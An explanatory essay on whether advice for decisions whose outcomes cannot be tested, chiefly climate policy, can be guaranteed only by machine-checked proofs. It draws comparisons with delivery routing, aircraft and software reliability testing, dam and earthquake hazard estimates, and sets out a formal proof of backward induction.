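# Justifying advice on decisions that cannot be tested: formal verification, validation and their limits

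## The problem, and the claim that only formal methods can guarantee such advice

Policy advice is a recommendation from experts to decision-makers. Governments take it on emission treaties, financial taxes and epidemic control, and firms take it on where to build and how to route their lorries. The people who receive it can seldom check the reasoning, so they look at results. A haulage firm that adopts a new delivery schedule can count late parcels and litres of fuel each evening, and after a month it knows fairly well whether the planner is worth the fee. This is an outcome test, which compares what followed from advice with what the advice predicted or promised.

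A government that takes advice to delay cutting greenhouse gas emissions for ten years cannot score that advice against the outcome. Botta, Brede and colleagues (2023) point out in *Responsibility Under Uncertainty* that emission decisions in the coming decades are crucial for events centuries and even millennia away, mainly because the processes that remove carbon dioxide from the air are very slow. There is also only one atmosphere, so nobody can try both choices and compare the results. A decision is untestable when its outcomes come too late, or too rarely, to correct the advice behind it.

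Nicola Botta, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and seven co-authors claimed in that 2023 paper that only formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a computer checks, can guarantee advice on decisions that cannot be tested. This claim makes sense only in light of the theory of decisions it came from.

### The parts of a decision problem

The paper treats climate policy as a sequential decision problem, a series of choices, each of which affects the later states and options. In its deliberately crude worked example, humanity is a single decision maker that chooses once a decade whether to start a "green" transition to a nearly carbon-free economy or to delay it. Once the transition has started, nothing can halt or reverse it.

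Five things define the problem, including its states and options. The states are the situations the decision maker may be in. The example has eight, one for each combination of three conditions: whether the green transition has started, whether the economy is strong or weak, and whether the world is committed to severe climate impacts. The options are the choices available in a given state. Before the green transition begins, the decision maker can start or delay it. Afterwards, there is nothing further to choose.

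The transition function gives the states that can follow a choice, with their probabilities where known. In the example, a decision to start the green transition fails with probability 0.1, because legislation stalls or another crisis takes over. If the green transition does start, a strong economy turns weak with probability 0.7, against 0.3 if it does not. The risk of committing the world to severe impacts in the first decade is 0.1 with the green transition and 0.3 without it; each later decade of delay carries a risk of 0.7. The authors chose these figures to fit the story. For a more realistic model, they would ask political scientists, economists and climate modellers. Where nobody can supply probabilities, it is enough to list the possible next states.

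A reward is the value the model assigns to one step. When the goal is to avoid both climate damage and economic downturns, the reward for a decade is 1 if it ends with a strong economy and an uncommitted world, and 0 otherwise. Since nobody knows the reward in advance, the problem also needs a measure, a rule that turns a set of uncertain values into one value. The measure used here is the average, weighted by probability.

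A single decade brings a reward if the decision to start takes effect (probability 0.9), the economy stays strong (0.3) and the world stays uncommitted (0.9), which contributes 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.243. The case where the decision fails to take effect adds 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.049, so starting is worth 0.292. The same calculation gives 0.468 for delaying, so a decision maker who looks only one decade ahead does better to delay. Over three decades or more, starting is better, as calculated by the method in "How a recommendation is proved optimal". If the choices are judged by their worst case instead of their average, they tie over one decade, because either can lead to a decade worth nothing.

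### Policies and fixed plans

In *Contributions to a computational theory of policy advice and avoidability*, Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2017) argue that under uncertainty, an adviser should use such a calculation to provide rules for choosing each action according to the circumstances, rather than a fixed plan. They suggest that advisers use traffic to explain why. Suppose a driver is told to turn left, turn right, wait ten seconds at the traffic light and turn right again. A driver who follows these directions to the letter will sooner or later cause an accident, because the light may stay red for longer than ten seconds or a lorry may block the turning. The driver needs rules that take account of what is on the road, such as waiting if the light is red and braking if someone steps out.

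Control theorists call such a rule a policy, using the word more narrowly than in everyday speech. A policy specifies which option to choose in each possible state, whereas a fixed plan lists the choices in advance. The two are equivalent only when the adviser knows the starting state exactly and every choice has a single possible consequence.

In all other cases the adviser cannot say today which options the decision maker will have at the second step. If the government in the emissions example decides to start a green transition, then ten years later the transition will most likely be under way and the government will have no choice left to make. With probability 0.1 it will face the old choice again, perhaps in a weaker economy. An instruction for the second decade, written now, would be pointless in the first case and possibly wrong in the second. But the adviser can work out, for each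 decade in turn, the best option in every state that might arise. The result is a sequence of policies, one for each decision, which Botta and colleagues regard as the most tangible thing that advice can deliver. They think the distinction between policies and fixed instructions matters especially where putting a decision into effect takes about as long as the process it is meant to steer, as with emission cuts. By the time the first instruction is in force, the situation that the second one assumed may no longer exist.

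### What the adviser promises

The 2017 paper identifies three gaps, one of which is confusion over whether advice should contain plans or policies. Another is that terms such as "sustainability", "avoidability" and "policy" have no settled technical meaning, and people use them vaguely or to express approval. Most of the paper is about defining such terms precisely. For example, it defines a future state as avoidable if, starting from the present, the decision maker could reach a different state at the same date, and could from there go on making decisions for an agreed number of further steps, whatever happens by chance. If there are finitely many states and options, and a few technical conditions hold, a computer can determine whether any given state is avoidable. According to the paper, such a test would be useful in negotiations.

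The third gap, according to the paper, is the lack of accountable contracts between the two parties. Decision makers "do not precisely know what kind of outcomes and guarantees they can expect" from acting on the advice. By contrast, a town that orders a bridge has a document that states the load the bridge must carry.

The theory suggests what a comparable document for policy advice might contain. Decision makers, experts in the field and perhaps modellers would first agree on the states and the options, which Botta and colleagues do not think decision makers can do alone. They would write down the transition function and the rewards. The rewards are the hard part in climate policy, for reasons discussed in "When the goal itself is disputed". They would also agree on a measure, and the adviser would have to explain how a different measure could change the recommendation. The adviser would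 then promise a sequence of policies that no other sequence can beat for that problem, given what the decision maker knows at each step.

Under a contract like this, the adviser would promise nothing about the climate of 2150. A government could follow the best possible policies and still end up with a weak economy in a world committed to severe impacts, because the transition function allows for that outcome. The government could fairly complain about the adviser only if another sequence of policies had been better on the agreed terms, or if the adviser had misled it about those terms.

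### Verification, validation, confirmation, guarantee

Someone still has to check that the adviser has kept such a contract. The several words for checking are easy to confuse.

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or design meets its specification, which is a written, exact statement of what a program, plan or system has to do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output is always in order. A test checks this for some lists, while a proof covers every possible list. *Responsibility under uncertainty and climate decision making*, a plain-language post about the 2023 paper, justifies formal verification on the grounds that careful testing can sometimes expose errors in a program but cannot show that there are none.

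The worry is practical for climate research, which depends on very large programs. According to *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025), modelling centres ought to use standard software tests far more than they do, and many available tools do not suit programs of this size. A model may no longer reproduce its old results digit for digit after a change of compiler or hardware. If modellers expect the change to have no effect on the science, they can instead compare many runs statistically, which is a sensible check but falls well short of a proof.

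Validation is the use of evidence to judge whether a model represents part of the world, such as an ocean or an economy, well enough for a stated purpose. Formal verification checks whether a program meets its specification. A model of the oceans can be wrong even if its program is flawless, because the theory behind it is mistaken, and it can still track the oceans tolerably well if the program has a bug.

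Confirmation is evidence that supports a model without proving it true. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a discussion of programming errors written partly as a dialogue, presents two views of it. On one view, a passed test adds nothing to confidence in a program, just as an experiment that fails to refute a theory does not show the theory to be correct. The other view relies on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Passing a test that a faulty program would probably have failed makes it more likely that the program is correct. On this view, support can accumulate and become strong without ever amounting to proof.

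A guarantee is a statement established from listed assumptions, and it is only as reliable as they are. If one assumption is that a decision to start the green transition takes effect nine times in ten, the guarantee does not cover a government that succeeds only half the time, and someone would have to redo the calculation for that government.

### The formal-guarantee claim

The claim appears in only a few sentences of the 2023 paper, among the clarifications and caveats at the end of its introduction. The paper is mainly about responsibility. It proposes to measure how much a decision matters by comparing the best choice available at that moment with the worst, assuming that later decisions are the best ones. The comparison is of little use if the supposed best choice is not really the best, and the paper stresses that the choice it identifies is provably the best.

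They argue that climate policy needs this standard because, unlike advice in engineering and logistics, "recommendations to decision makers in matters of climate policy cannot undergo empirical verification". ("Empirical verification" here means an outcome test, not formal verification.) They conclude that in this field "the only guarantees that advisors can provide" are those that rest on formal methods and verified computation, which they call the highest standard of correctness that science can offer today.

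This does not commit them to the view that proofs can replace data. They describe their own results as a logical consequence of their stated assumptions and goals, free of programming errors, and they expressly decline to recommend any climate action. Three years later, in *Pareto climate economics*, Botta, Jansson and Richter (2026) wrote that quantitative advice on climate spending would need, beyond scenarios and model runs, a rigorous theory of uncertainty, separate estimates of the uncertainty due to ignorance and to chance, and trustworthy methods of computation where goals compete. They also called value judgments unavoidable, and conceded that how to build all this into rigorous methods is "far from clear".

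In *Optimization under uncertainty*, Jansson, Botta and Richter (2025) recommend extensive property-based testing where formal verification is not viable. A computer generates random cases, 10,000 at a time in some of their examples, and checks each one against the specification. By the reasoning of the 2023 paper, such tests can provide evidence that a program meets its specification but cannot guarantee it.

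The argument for the formal-guarantee claim has four premises:

1. Outcomes can test advice in engineering and logistics.
2. Outcomes cannot test advice on climate policy.
3. A guarantee for advice comes either from outcome tests or from formal methods.
4. Formal methods can supply a guarantee for advice on climate policy.

Premise 3 is unstated, but the word "only" depends on it. If guarantees could come from a source other than outcome tests and formal methods, the lack of outcome tests would not leave formal methods as the only candidate. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that any guarantee for climate advice must come from formal methods. This would be true even if formal methods could guarantee nothing, so the argument also needs premise 4. The deduction does not need premise 1, which explains why nobody asks the haulage firm's planner for a machine-checked proof.

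## What makes a decision untestable, and how engineering and logistics differ

Under premises 1 and 2, outcomes can test advice in engineering and logistics but not in climate policy. Yet the same mathematics applies to all three fields. *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions* (Botta, Jansson and colleagues, 2017) presents a single program, with a single machine-checked proof, for a class of problems that includes scheduling, packing a knapsack and models of international environmental agreements. The program adds up the rewards in the same way whether an option burns fuel or cuts emissions. Climate advice must therefore differ in what the adviser learns after the decision maker has acted.

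The haulage firm's new schedule is easy to judge for several reasons besides the quick results. The firm can try it again tomorrow and knows what the old schedule cost. A bad week loses it a few customers at most, and one firm's vans do not noticeably change the traffic. If any of these conditions is missing, an outcome test becomes harder to run or interpret.

### Five obstacles to an outcome test

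Delay is the most obvious obstacle to testing a decision. According to Botta and colleagues, most attempts to estimate the impact of near-term climate policies compare costs and benefits over one or two hundred years, although the effects last much longer. Even on the shorter scale, the advisers will die before the outcome is known. A repository for nuclear waste raises the same difficulty. Advisers can sometimes shorten the wait by watching for an early sign, as doctors do when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting twenty years to count strokes. But someone has to establish that the sign predicts the result, which means waiting for the results at least once.

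A result that comes quickly may still provide little evidence if it comes only once. In the worked example from the 2023 paper, a decision to delay the green transition gives a 0.468 chance that the next decade ends well. Suppose a critic thinks the true chance is 0.292. If the decade ends badly, the adviser can reply that the original figure also made a bad decade more likely than a good one. To tell the two figures apart at commonly accepted error rates (5% in one direction and 20% in the other), they would need about fifty decades, all starting from the same state.

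Nobody sees what the rejected option would have brought, either. A government that starts the transition and runs into a recession cannot find out whether the recession would have come anyway. The haulage firm also cannot send the same van out by two routes on the same morning, but it can put half of its two hundred vans on the new schedule and compare the averages. The government cannot do this because there is only one atmosphere. The lack of a comparison therefore matters most when the decision also cannot be repeated.

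Some tests are possible, but nobody would run them. For example, the operator of a nuclear power station could test the containment building by letting the reactor core melt. Engineers instead look for a substitute whose failure would do little harm, such as a single component, a scale model or an empty airframe in a hangar. The main substitutes for the atmosphere are computer models. Modellers can run them over a past period and compare the results with what happened. This is called a hindcast, and it checks the model but not the advice based on it.

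Finally, advice can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an epidemiologist forecasts 10,000 hospital admissions unless the schools close. The government closes them and 2,000 people are admitted. The forecast assumed the schools would stay open, so the lower number neither confirms nor refutes it. A warning that a bank is about to fail may also set off the withdrawals that ruin it, which makes the warning look correct. Advice can have this effect in logistics too. Sending one van on a better route leaves the traffic as it was, but a navigation app that sends every driver down the same side street will cause a jam there.

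### A routing system on the road

The American parcel company UPS spent about ten years developing and deploying ORION, a system that sets the order of the day's stops for each of the company's 55,000 drivers in the United States. A typical driver serves 140 to 160 customers, some of whom have paid for delivery within a set time. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company tested ORION, including an early attempt that failed.

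In the laboratory, the first version appeared to produce savings. The team then loaded the stops of a real route onto a tablet and followed the recommended order in a car. After several months, they concluded that drivers could not use the routes. The order of stops changed too much from day to day and did not account for how packages were stacked in the van, so drivers would lose time searching for them. The routes scheduled business deliveries near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages from those businesses. The map also showed customers in the wrong places. The company stopped the tests and gave the team twelve months to prove the idea or close the project.

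A proof that those first routes were the cheapest for the problem as stated would not have fixed any of these faults. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few rules defining a good route. The team had to discover such rules by building routes by hand for a delivery round in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and analysing them. They then limited how far a customer could move from their usual place in the order, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. In October 2007 they took the vice president for industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped the ride and asked whether the company had been telling its drivers to do the wrong thing all those years, and rewarding them for it.

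The team then ran a pilot in 2008 at a depot in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. It optimised all the depot's routes together so that no route could improve at the expense of another. The overall result did not improve at first, but Holland and colleagues report significant benefits once the team had corrected the data and trained the drivers and managers. UPS repeated the pilot at two similar depots in 2009, and then at eight more. The number of drivers using the system rose from 21 in 2008 to 268 in 2010 and 7,150 in 2013. UPS has since put the savings at about 100 million miles and 10 million gallons of fuel a year. This is the company's own figure, but even much smaller savings would show up in its fuel bills.

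A firm can also run a backtest, applying the new method to past days and comparing the results with what the drivers did. In one such comparison, ORION's route was 30 miles shorter than the driver's. Backtests are cheap and fast, but the driver took only one of the two routes. The length and duration of the other come from a map, and the team found commercial maps too imprecise for its purposes. A backtest on those maps could have shown savings that did not exist.

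A controlled trial deals with this better. A firm with a hundred depots can give the new system to fifty chosen at random and leave the others unchanged for several months. A mild winter or a rush of orders then affects both groups about equally, whereas in a before-and-after comparison it could be mistaken for an effect of the system. The firm can't observe how any one depot would have done under the other choice, but comparing the two groups gives a good estimate of the average difference.

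### Breaking a wing

Aircraft designers may have only one airframe to spare for experiments, rather than 55,000 drivers. Before a new airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer normally fixes a complete airframe in a steel rig and bends the wings upwards with hydraulic jacks, a little further at each step. American and European rules require the structure to support 1.5 times the limit load for at least three seconds without failing. The limit load is the highest load that the designers expect the wing to meet in service.

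At each step, gauges fixed to the structure measure how far the metal has stretched, and the engineers compare the readings with their calculations. They have tested hundreds of predictions long before anything breaks. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, slightly short of the target. Airbus learned that the advice was wrong by a few per cent without anyone dying, and it strengthened the design.

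The 1.5 is a safety factor, the ratio of the load that a structure must be able to carry to the highest load expected, called the limit load. It allows for whatever the designers cannot calculate exactly, such as a weak batch of metal, small flaws in assembly or an unusually rough manoeuvre. One test covers a whole range of conditions because a wing that holds at 1.5 times the limit load will also hold at every smaller load of the same kind.

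The wing test does not cover fatigue. Metal can crack after many thousands of small loads, so manufacturers test for this separately. The test also cannot show whether the limit load is right, because that load is an estimate of the gusts and manoeuvres the aircraft will meet.

### The arithmetic of rare failure

If a device fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials, the chance that it survives *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* still reasonably compatible with a clean record can be taken as the value that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, this value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* trials without failure, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is at most about 3/*n*.

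Three hundred trials without a failure support an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the probability of failure, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. For a single clean trial, the exact calculation rules out only failure probabilities above 95%. One wing test can still persuade engineers and regulators because they combine it with a well-tested theory of how metal bends and breaks.

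Software has no such theory. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a safety margin requires an identifiable stress and a system that responds smoothly to it. A program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of an obscure combination of events, without anything resembling an overload. A tester who treats the program as a closed box can only count its successes and failures.

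The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To support that figure at 95% confidence, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running side by side. The requirement is not absurdly strict, because by the calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and the system being tested is one of many on board.

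Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reported an even longer time the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but the researchers note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

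Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian calculation. An observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for some period without failing, say a thousand hours, should expect an even chance that it will run for the same period again without failing. An observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, must be nearly convinced before the test that the program will run that long.

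Repairing the program after each failure and projecting the improvement forward does not make the testing feasible, because each remaining fault appears more rarely than the one before. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure rate of one program fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years.

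Having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority output does not shorten the testing needed. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs each and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a tester would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

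Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives an input only once a day in service, and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million. They consider this case unrepresentative of the control systems they were interested in, because slow systems usually need more time per input. A tester could run decisions made once a decade this quickly only inside a model, and would then learn how the advice performs in the model rather than in practice.

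Later writers mostly adjusted these conclusions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found, twenty years on, that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also complained that readers wrongly credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The feasible limit depends on the system, the strength of the claim and the confidence required.

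Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that safety standards will omit such measurement because it is not always practical, and that firms that only follow a standard will then miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that a claim such as "fewer than one failure in a thousand demands" is itself uncertain, and that evidence can rarely remove all doubt.

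Aircraft entered service before the question was settled. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased the certification guidance of the time as requiring a very low failure probability, accepting that nobody could demonstrate it, and then relying on some other, insufficient method. Some people called this paraphrase a caricature. Large fleets eventually accumulate the hours that a test would need, but this evidence comes after the decision to fly, from flights carrying passengers.

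Flight-control software is a counterexample to premise 1 if the premise is meant to cover all of engineering. Butler and Finelli observe that, for systems this reliable, nobody can measure whether formal verification works better than voting between versions. The choice of design method has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

### Ten thousand years of floods and earthquakes

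Dams are a very traditional kind of engineering. Several countries expect large dams above populated valleys to withstand the 10,000-year flood, which the river has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any given year. Hydrologists usually have several decades of river measurements, or about a century at best. To estimate the size of this flood, they fit a curve to the largest flow of each year and extend it far beyond the data.

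A century of service does little to test the estimate. The chance that no larger flood reaches the dam in that time is 99% if the estimate is right, and still 90% if such floods are ten times as frequent.

Pooling many dams helps somewhat. A thousand dams observed for a century provide 100,000 dam-years, in which about ten floods should exceed the estimates if the estimates are right, and about a hundred if the true frequency is ten times higher. The count could therefore reveal a bad estimation method. But neighbouring dams share the same storms, so they are not independent trials, and a method that is accurate on average could still be wrong about a particular valley.

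Earthquakes pose the same problem. According to *Age constraints on unstable landforms at a near fault site*, a New Zealand research report, the main issue with methods for estimating seismic hazard is that their estimates cannot be validated. *Use of precariously-balanced rocks to test the New Zealand seismic hazard model* (2004) reports that earlier tests of the country's models had covered only the historical period of about 160 years. In some places, balanced rocks provide a much longer record. A boulder on a narrow base will topple if the ground shakes hard enough, so one that is still standing shows that the ground has not shaken that hard since the boulder came to rest there.

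Geologists estimate how long such a rock has been in its fragile position, often from atoms that cosmic rays produce in exposed stone, and how strong the shaking would have to be to topple it. They can then calculate how likely the rock was to survive under a given hazard model, and give less weight to models that make its survival very unlikely. Parsons (2020) reports that some rocks studied in California have been in place for at least 20,000 years. Treating that period as 20,000 annual trials in which the rock never toppled puts the yearly chance of shaking strong enough to topple it below about 1 in 6,700.

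The Clyde Dam, the largest concrete dam in New Zealand, was the first major existing structure for which engineers formally used precariously balanced rocks to set the design shaking. Its builders in the 1980s designed it for a peak ground acceleration of 0.54*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A later estimate of the 10,000-year shaking came to 0.96*g*, largely because geologists had revised the position of a nearby fault and taken account of stronger shaking on one side of it. Mark Stirling, who led the study, said in an account by the University of Otago (2021) that his team knew shaking that strong would knock down the balanced rocks close to the dam. Stirling, McVerry and colleagues (2020), in *First-Time Use of Precariously-Balanced Rocks to Constrain Seismic Hazard Estimates*, examined the age and fragility of seven rocks and settled on 0.55*g*. Part of the reduction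 came from the team's updates to the equations that predict ground motion.

Studies of other sites have found changes of similar size. *Earthquake hazard uncertainties improved using precariously balanced rocks* (Rood, Rood and colleagues, 2020) reduced the uncertainty of hazard estimates for coastal central California by 49%. Rood, Stafford and Rood (2024) found that the survival of five rocks cut the average estimate of the 10,000-year shaking for a stretch of the San Andreas fault by 65%. An estimate that a few rocks can change this much was much less secure than its users may have assumed.

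The direction of these corrections calls for some caution, because a standing rock can show that a model predicts too much shaking, but a fallen one is weak evidence that a model predicts too little. It may have toppled for other reasons, and geologists look for rocks that are still upright. The calculation of 1 in 6,700 assumes that nobody picked the rock because it had survived, but that is why it was picked. Using several rocks of different ages at one site reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Water Power Magazine's *A world first for Clyde Dam*, Stirling acknowledges that the work was funded by Contact Energy, which owns the dam and stood to benefit from a lower estimate, although that does not make the estimate wrong.

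In the same article, Stirling calls the method the only way to evaluate hazard models over such long periods. It is a form of validation, but it does not test the advice about the dam, which would require the 10,000-year earthquake to occur. Still, the evidence goes back much further than instrument records and could have shown the engineers to be wrong, so they are in a better position than someone who has only the model.

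### Testability by degrees

How testable advice is depends partly on how much the adviser claims. Testing whether a flight-control program fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten machines can complete in four months. The same program in the same industry cannot be tested against a limit of once in a billion hours.

Some advice on climate policy is also testable. A city that opens cooling centres whenever forecasters expect a heatwave gets new results every summer, and can compare districts with and without a centre. An adviser who recommends a carbon tax may predict that fuel sales will fall by 5% within three years. The sales figures will help test that prediction, especially if a similar region next door has no tax, but they will not show whether the tax was worth having for its effect on the climate in 2300.

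Premises 1 and 2 are therefore too broad if read as statements about whole fields. Botta and colleagues are right about the decision that concerns them most, whether to begin a global transition now or ten years from now. That decision faces all five obstacles at once, and evidence from early signs or from the past bears on only parts of the answer. But a dam designer who chooses a spillway for the 10,000-year flood faces several of the same obstacles, and so does a regulator who approves flight-control software. The claim that only formal methods can guarantee advice that outcomes cannot test would apply to these decisions too.

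## How a recommendation is proved optimal

Premise 4 holds that formal methods can supply a guarantee for advice on climate policy. The adviser guarantees that no other sequence of policies can do better than the recommended one for the agreed problem. Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2018), in *The impact of uncertainty on optimal emission policies*, point out that testing cannot in general establish optimality, and that proving it is difficult but still easier than testing it.

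In the emissions example, a policy for one decade picks "start" or "delay" in each of the four states where the green transition has not begun. There are 16 such policies, so there are 16⁷, or about 268 million, possible sequences over seven decades. Testing a million alternatives to the recommended sequence without finding a better one would cover less than half a per cent of them. A computer could check the rest, but with forty such states instead of four, a single decade would have about a trillion policies.

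### How a program can be a proof

In most programming languages every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the system will not run a program that multiplies a number by a name. Types can be much more detailed in Idris, the language in which Botta and his co-authors wrote their theory, because they can depend on values. For example, "list of three numbers" and "list of four numbers" are different types. A programmer can declare that a function for extracting the first item of a list accepts only lists with at least one item. Before the program runs, the type checker compares every expression with its declared type and rejects any program that might apply the function to an empty list. Agda, Coq and Lean also allow types that depend on values.

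A type can also state a proposition. In Idris, "2 + 3 = 5" is a type with a value that the programmer can write down immediately, because both sides evaluate to the same number. "2 + 3 = 6" is also a type, but it has no values. To prove a proposition in such a language, the programmer writes a value of the corresponding type, and the type checker confirms that the value has that type.

A proof of a general statement is a function. For example, a proof that 1 × *y* = *y* for every number *y* takes any *y* and returns a proof for that particular *y*. A proof that P implies Q is also a function, which turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To prove that something exists, the programmer supplies an example and a proof that it has the required property. Logicians call this match between programs and proofs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

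Under the correspondence, a program that calls itself becomes a proof by induction. Botta and colleagues illustrate this in their 2017 theory with the rule that *x*ᵐ × *x*ⁿ = *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ. If *m* is zero, the rule reduces to 1 × *x*ⁿ = *x*ⁿ. For any larger *m*, the proof calls itself to obtain the rule for *m* − 1 and multiplies both sides by *x*. Each call is for a smaller *m*, so the calls end at zero, and a few lines of program prove the rule for every whole number *m*.

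This only works if every function used in a proof returns a result for every input. If a programmer could take the first item of an empty list, they could make an empty list of proofs that 3 = 5, and its "first item" would be a proof that 3 = 5. A definition that only refers back to itself could also prove anything. Idris therefore includes a check that warns of missing cases and of definitions that might never finish.

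People still have to write most of the proof. Idris can fill in some parts, but it mainly checks each step against the rules, which is much easier than finding the steps. A computation is verified if the program that performs it comes with a proof, checked this way, that the program meets its specification. The specification may be too weak or may describe the wrong thing, a problem discussed in "What a proof of correctness leaves open".

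### The value of a sequence of policies

An adviser using the 2017 method first writes down the parts of the decision problem and a rule for adding up rewards. The rule may be ordinary addition or may give later rewards less weight. The type of the options depends on the state, so the type checker rejects a policy that recommends starting a transition in a state where it has already begun.

A smaller problem than the emissions example is enough to show the method at work. The world is either uncommitted or committed to severe climate impacts. A committed world stays committed, pays nothing and leaves nothing to decide. In the uncommitted state there are two options:

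| Option | Chance of staying uncommitted | Reward if it does | Reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.90 | 8 | 0 |
| Delay | 0.75 | 10 | 2 |

There are two decisions to make, and the measure is the average.

The value of a sequence of policies depends on the state in which the decision maker starts. Botta and colleagues define it step by step. An empty sequence is worth zero, because no decisions remain and no rewards follow. For a longer sequence, the program takes the option that the first policy picks. For each state that may follow, it adds the reward for getting there to the value of the remaining policies from there. It then applies the measure to these sums. If *p* is the first policy, *ps* the rest and *x* the starting state, and the measure is the average, then

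V(*p* then *ps*, *x*) = Σ P(*x′*) × [ reward(*x′*) + V(*ps*, *x′*) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states *x′*, and both their probabilities and the rewards depend on *x* and on the option that *p* picks there.

When only one decision is left, Act is worth 0.90 × 8 = 7.2 and Delay is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.0. A plan to act first, and then delay if the world is still uncommitted, has an expected value of 0.90 × (8 + 8.0) = 14.4.

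Listing everything that could happen under this plan gives the same figure. The world stays uncommitted throughout with probability 0.675, for a total reward of 18. With probability 0.225 it becomes committed at the second step, for a total of 10, and with probability 0.1 it becomes committed at once, for a total of 0. The average is 12.15 + 2.25 = 14.4. The 2017 theory includes a program that produces such lists for any sequence of policies, so an adviser can show a decision maker every future the model allows, with its probability. This is useful when several sequences have the same value and the decision maker has other reasons to prefer one of them.

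### Bellman's principle

A sequence of policies is optimal if no other sequence of the same length has a higher value from any starting state. The condition must cover every starting state because the decision maker's state at the second step depends on chance, and the advice has to be the best available there too.

The two-step problem has only four sequences to compare, since the committed state offers no choice. Starting from the uncommitted state, their values are:

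- Act, then Delay: 14.4
- Delay, then Delay: 14.0
- Act, then Act: 13.68
- Delay, then Act: 13.4

Backward induction finds the best of them without listing them all. It starts with the last decision, where Delay has the higher value, 8.0 against 7.2. It then uses 8.0 as the value of reaching the last decision in an uncommitted world and compares the options for the first decision. Act is worth 14.4, as before, and Delay is worth 0.75 × (10 + 8.0) + 0.25 × 2 = 14.0, so Act is the better first choice.

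The recommendation changes between the two steps although the world and the options are the same. Acting lowers the average reward at each step by 0.8 and raises the chance of keeping an uncommitted world by 0.15. Acting is therefore worthwhile when the future value of an uncommitted world is more than 0.8 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.3. That value is 8.0 before the first decision and zero after the last, because the model stops there.

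In 1957 the American mathematician Richard Bellman stated the principle that justifies working backwards. Suppose *ps* is an optimal sequence of policies for the later decisions, and *p* is a policy for the present decision. Botta and colleagues call *p* an optimal extension of *ps* if no other policy, followed by *ps*, does better from any state. Bellman's principle is that *p* followed by *ps* is then optimal for the present and later decisions together.

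The proof takes any rival sequence and changes it in two moves, neither of which can lower its value. The first move keeps the rival's present policy but replaces its later policies with *ps*, which is at least as good from every state that may come next. The second replaces the present policy with *p*, which is an optimal extension. In the example, the rival "Delay, then Act" rises from 13.4 to 14.0 when Delay replaces Act at the second step, and to 14.4 when Act replaces Delay at the first. Because these moves turn any rival into the proposed sequence, no rival can have a higher value.

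The first move depends on two conditions. Adding the same reward to two values must preserve their order, and the measure must not fall when some of the uncertain values rise. The average and the worst case satisfy the second condition, called monotonicity, but the most probable value does not. Suppose a choice leads to a value of 5 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.3. Its most probable value is 5. If the lowest value rises from 1 to 2, the most probable value becomes 2, with probability 0.6, so the measure falls even though the choice has improved. According to the 2018 paper, advisers are responsible for keeping such measures out of decisions.

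### The proof of backward induction

Bellman's principle makes the proof for the whole method short. The empty sequence is optimal because it is the only sequence of length zero. If the method has produced an optimal sequence for the later steps, it adds an optimal extension, and by Bellman's principle the longer sequence is also optimal. In Idris, this proof is a program that calls itself on one step fewer, like the proof of the rule for powers. The type checker accepts this one program as a proof for every number of steps.

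The last step is to find an optimal extension. If each state has finitely many options, the program can compute the value of every option and keep the best. If a carbon tax can be set at any level, the options are infinite, and the adviser has to supply another method of finding the maximum and prove that it works. Botta and colleagues concede that assuming the maximum can be found is, in principle, a strong assumption. They also suspect that theories which never mention this assumption rely on it anyway.

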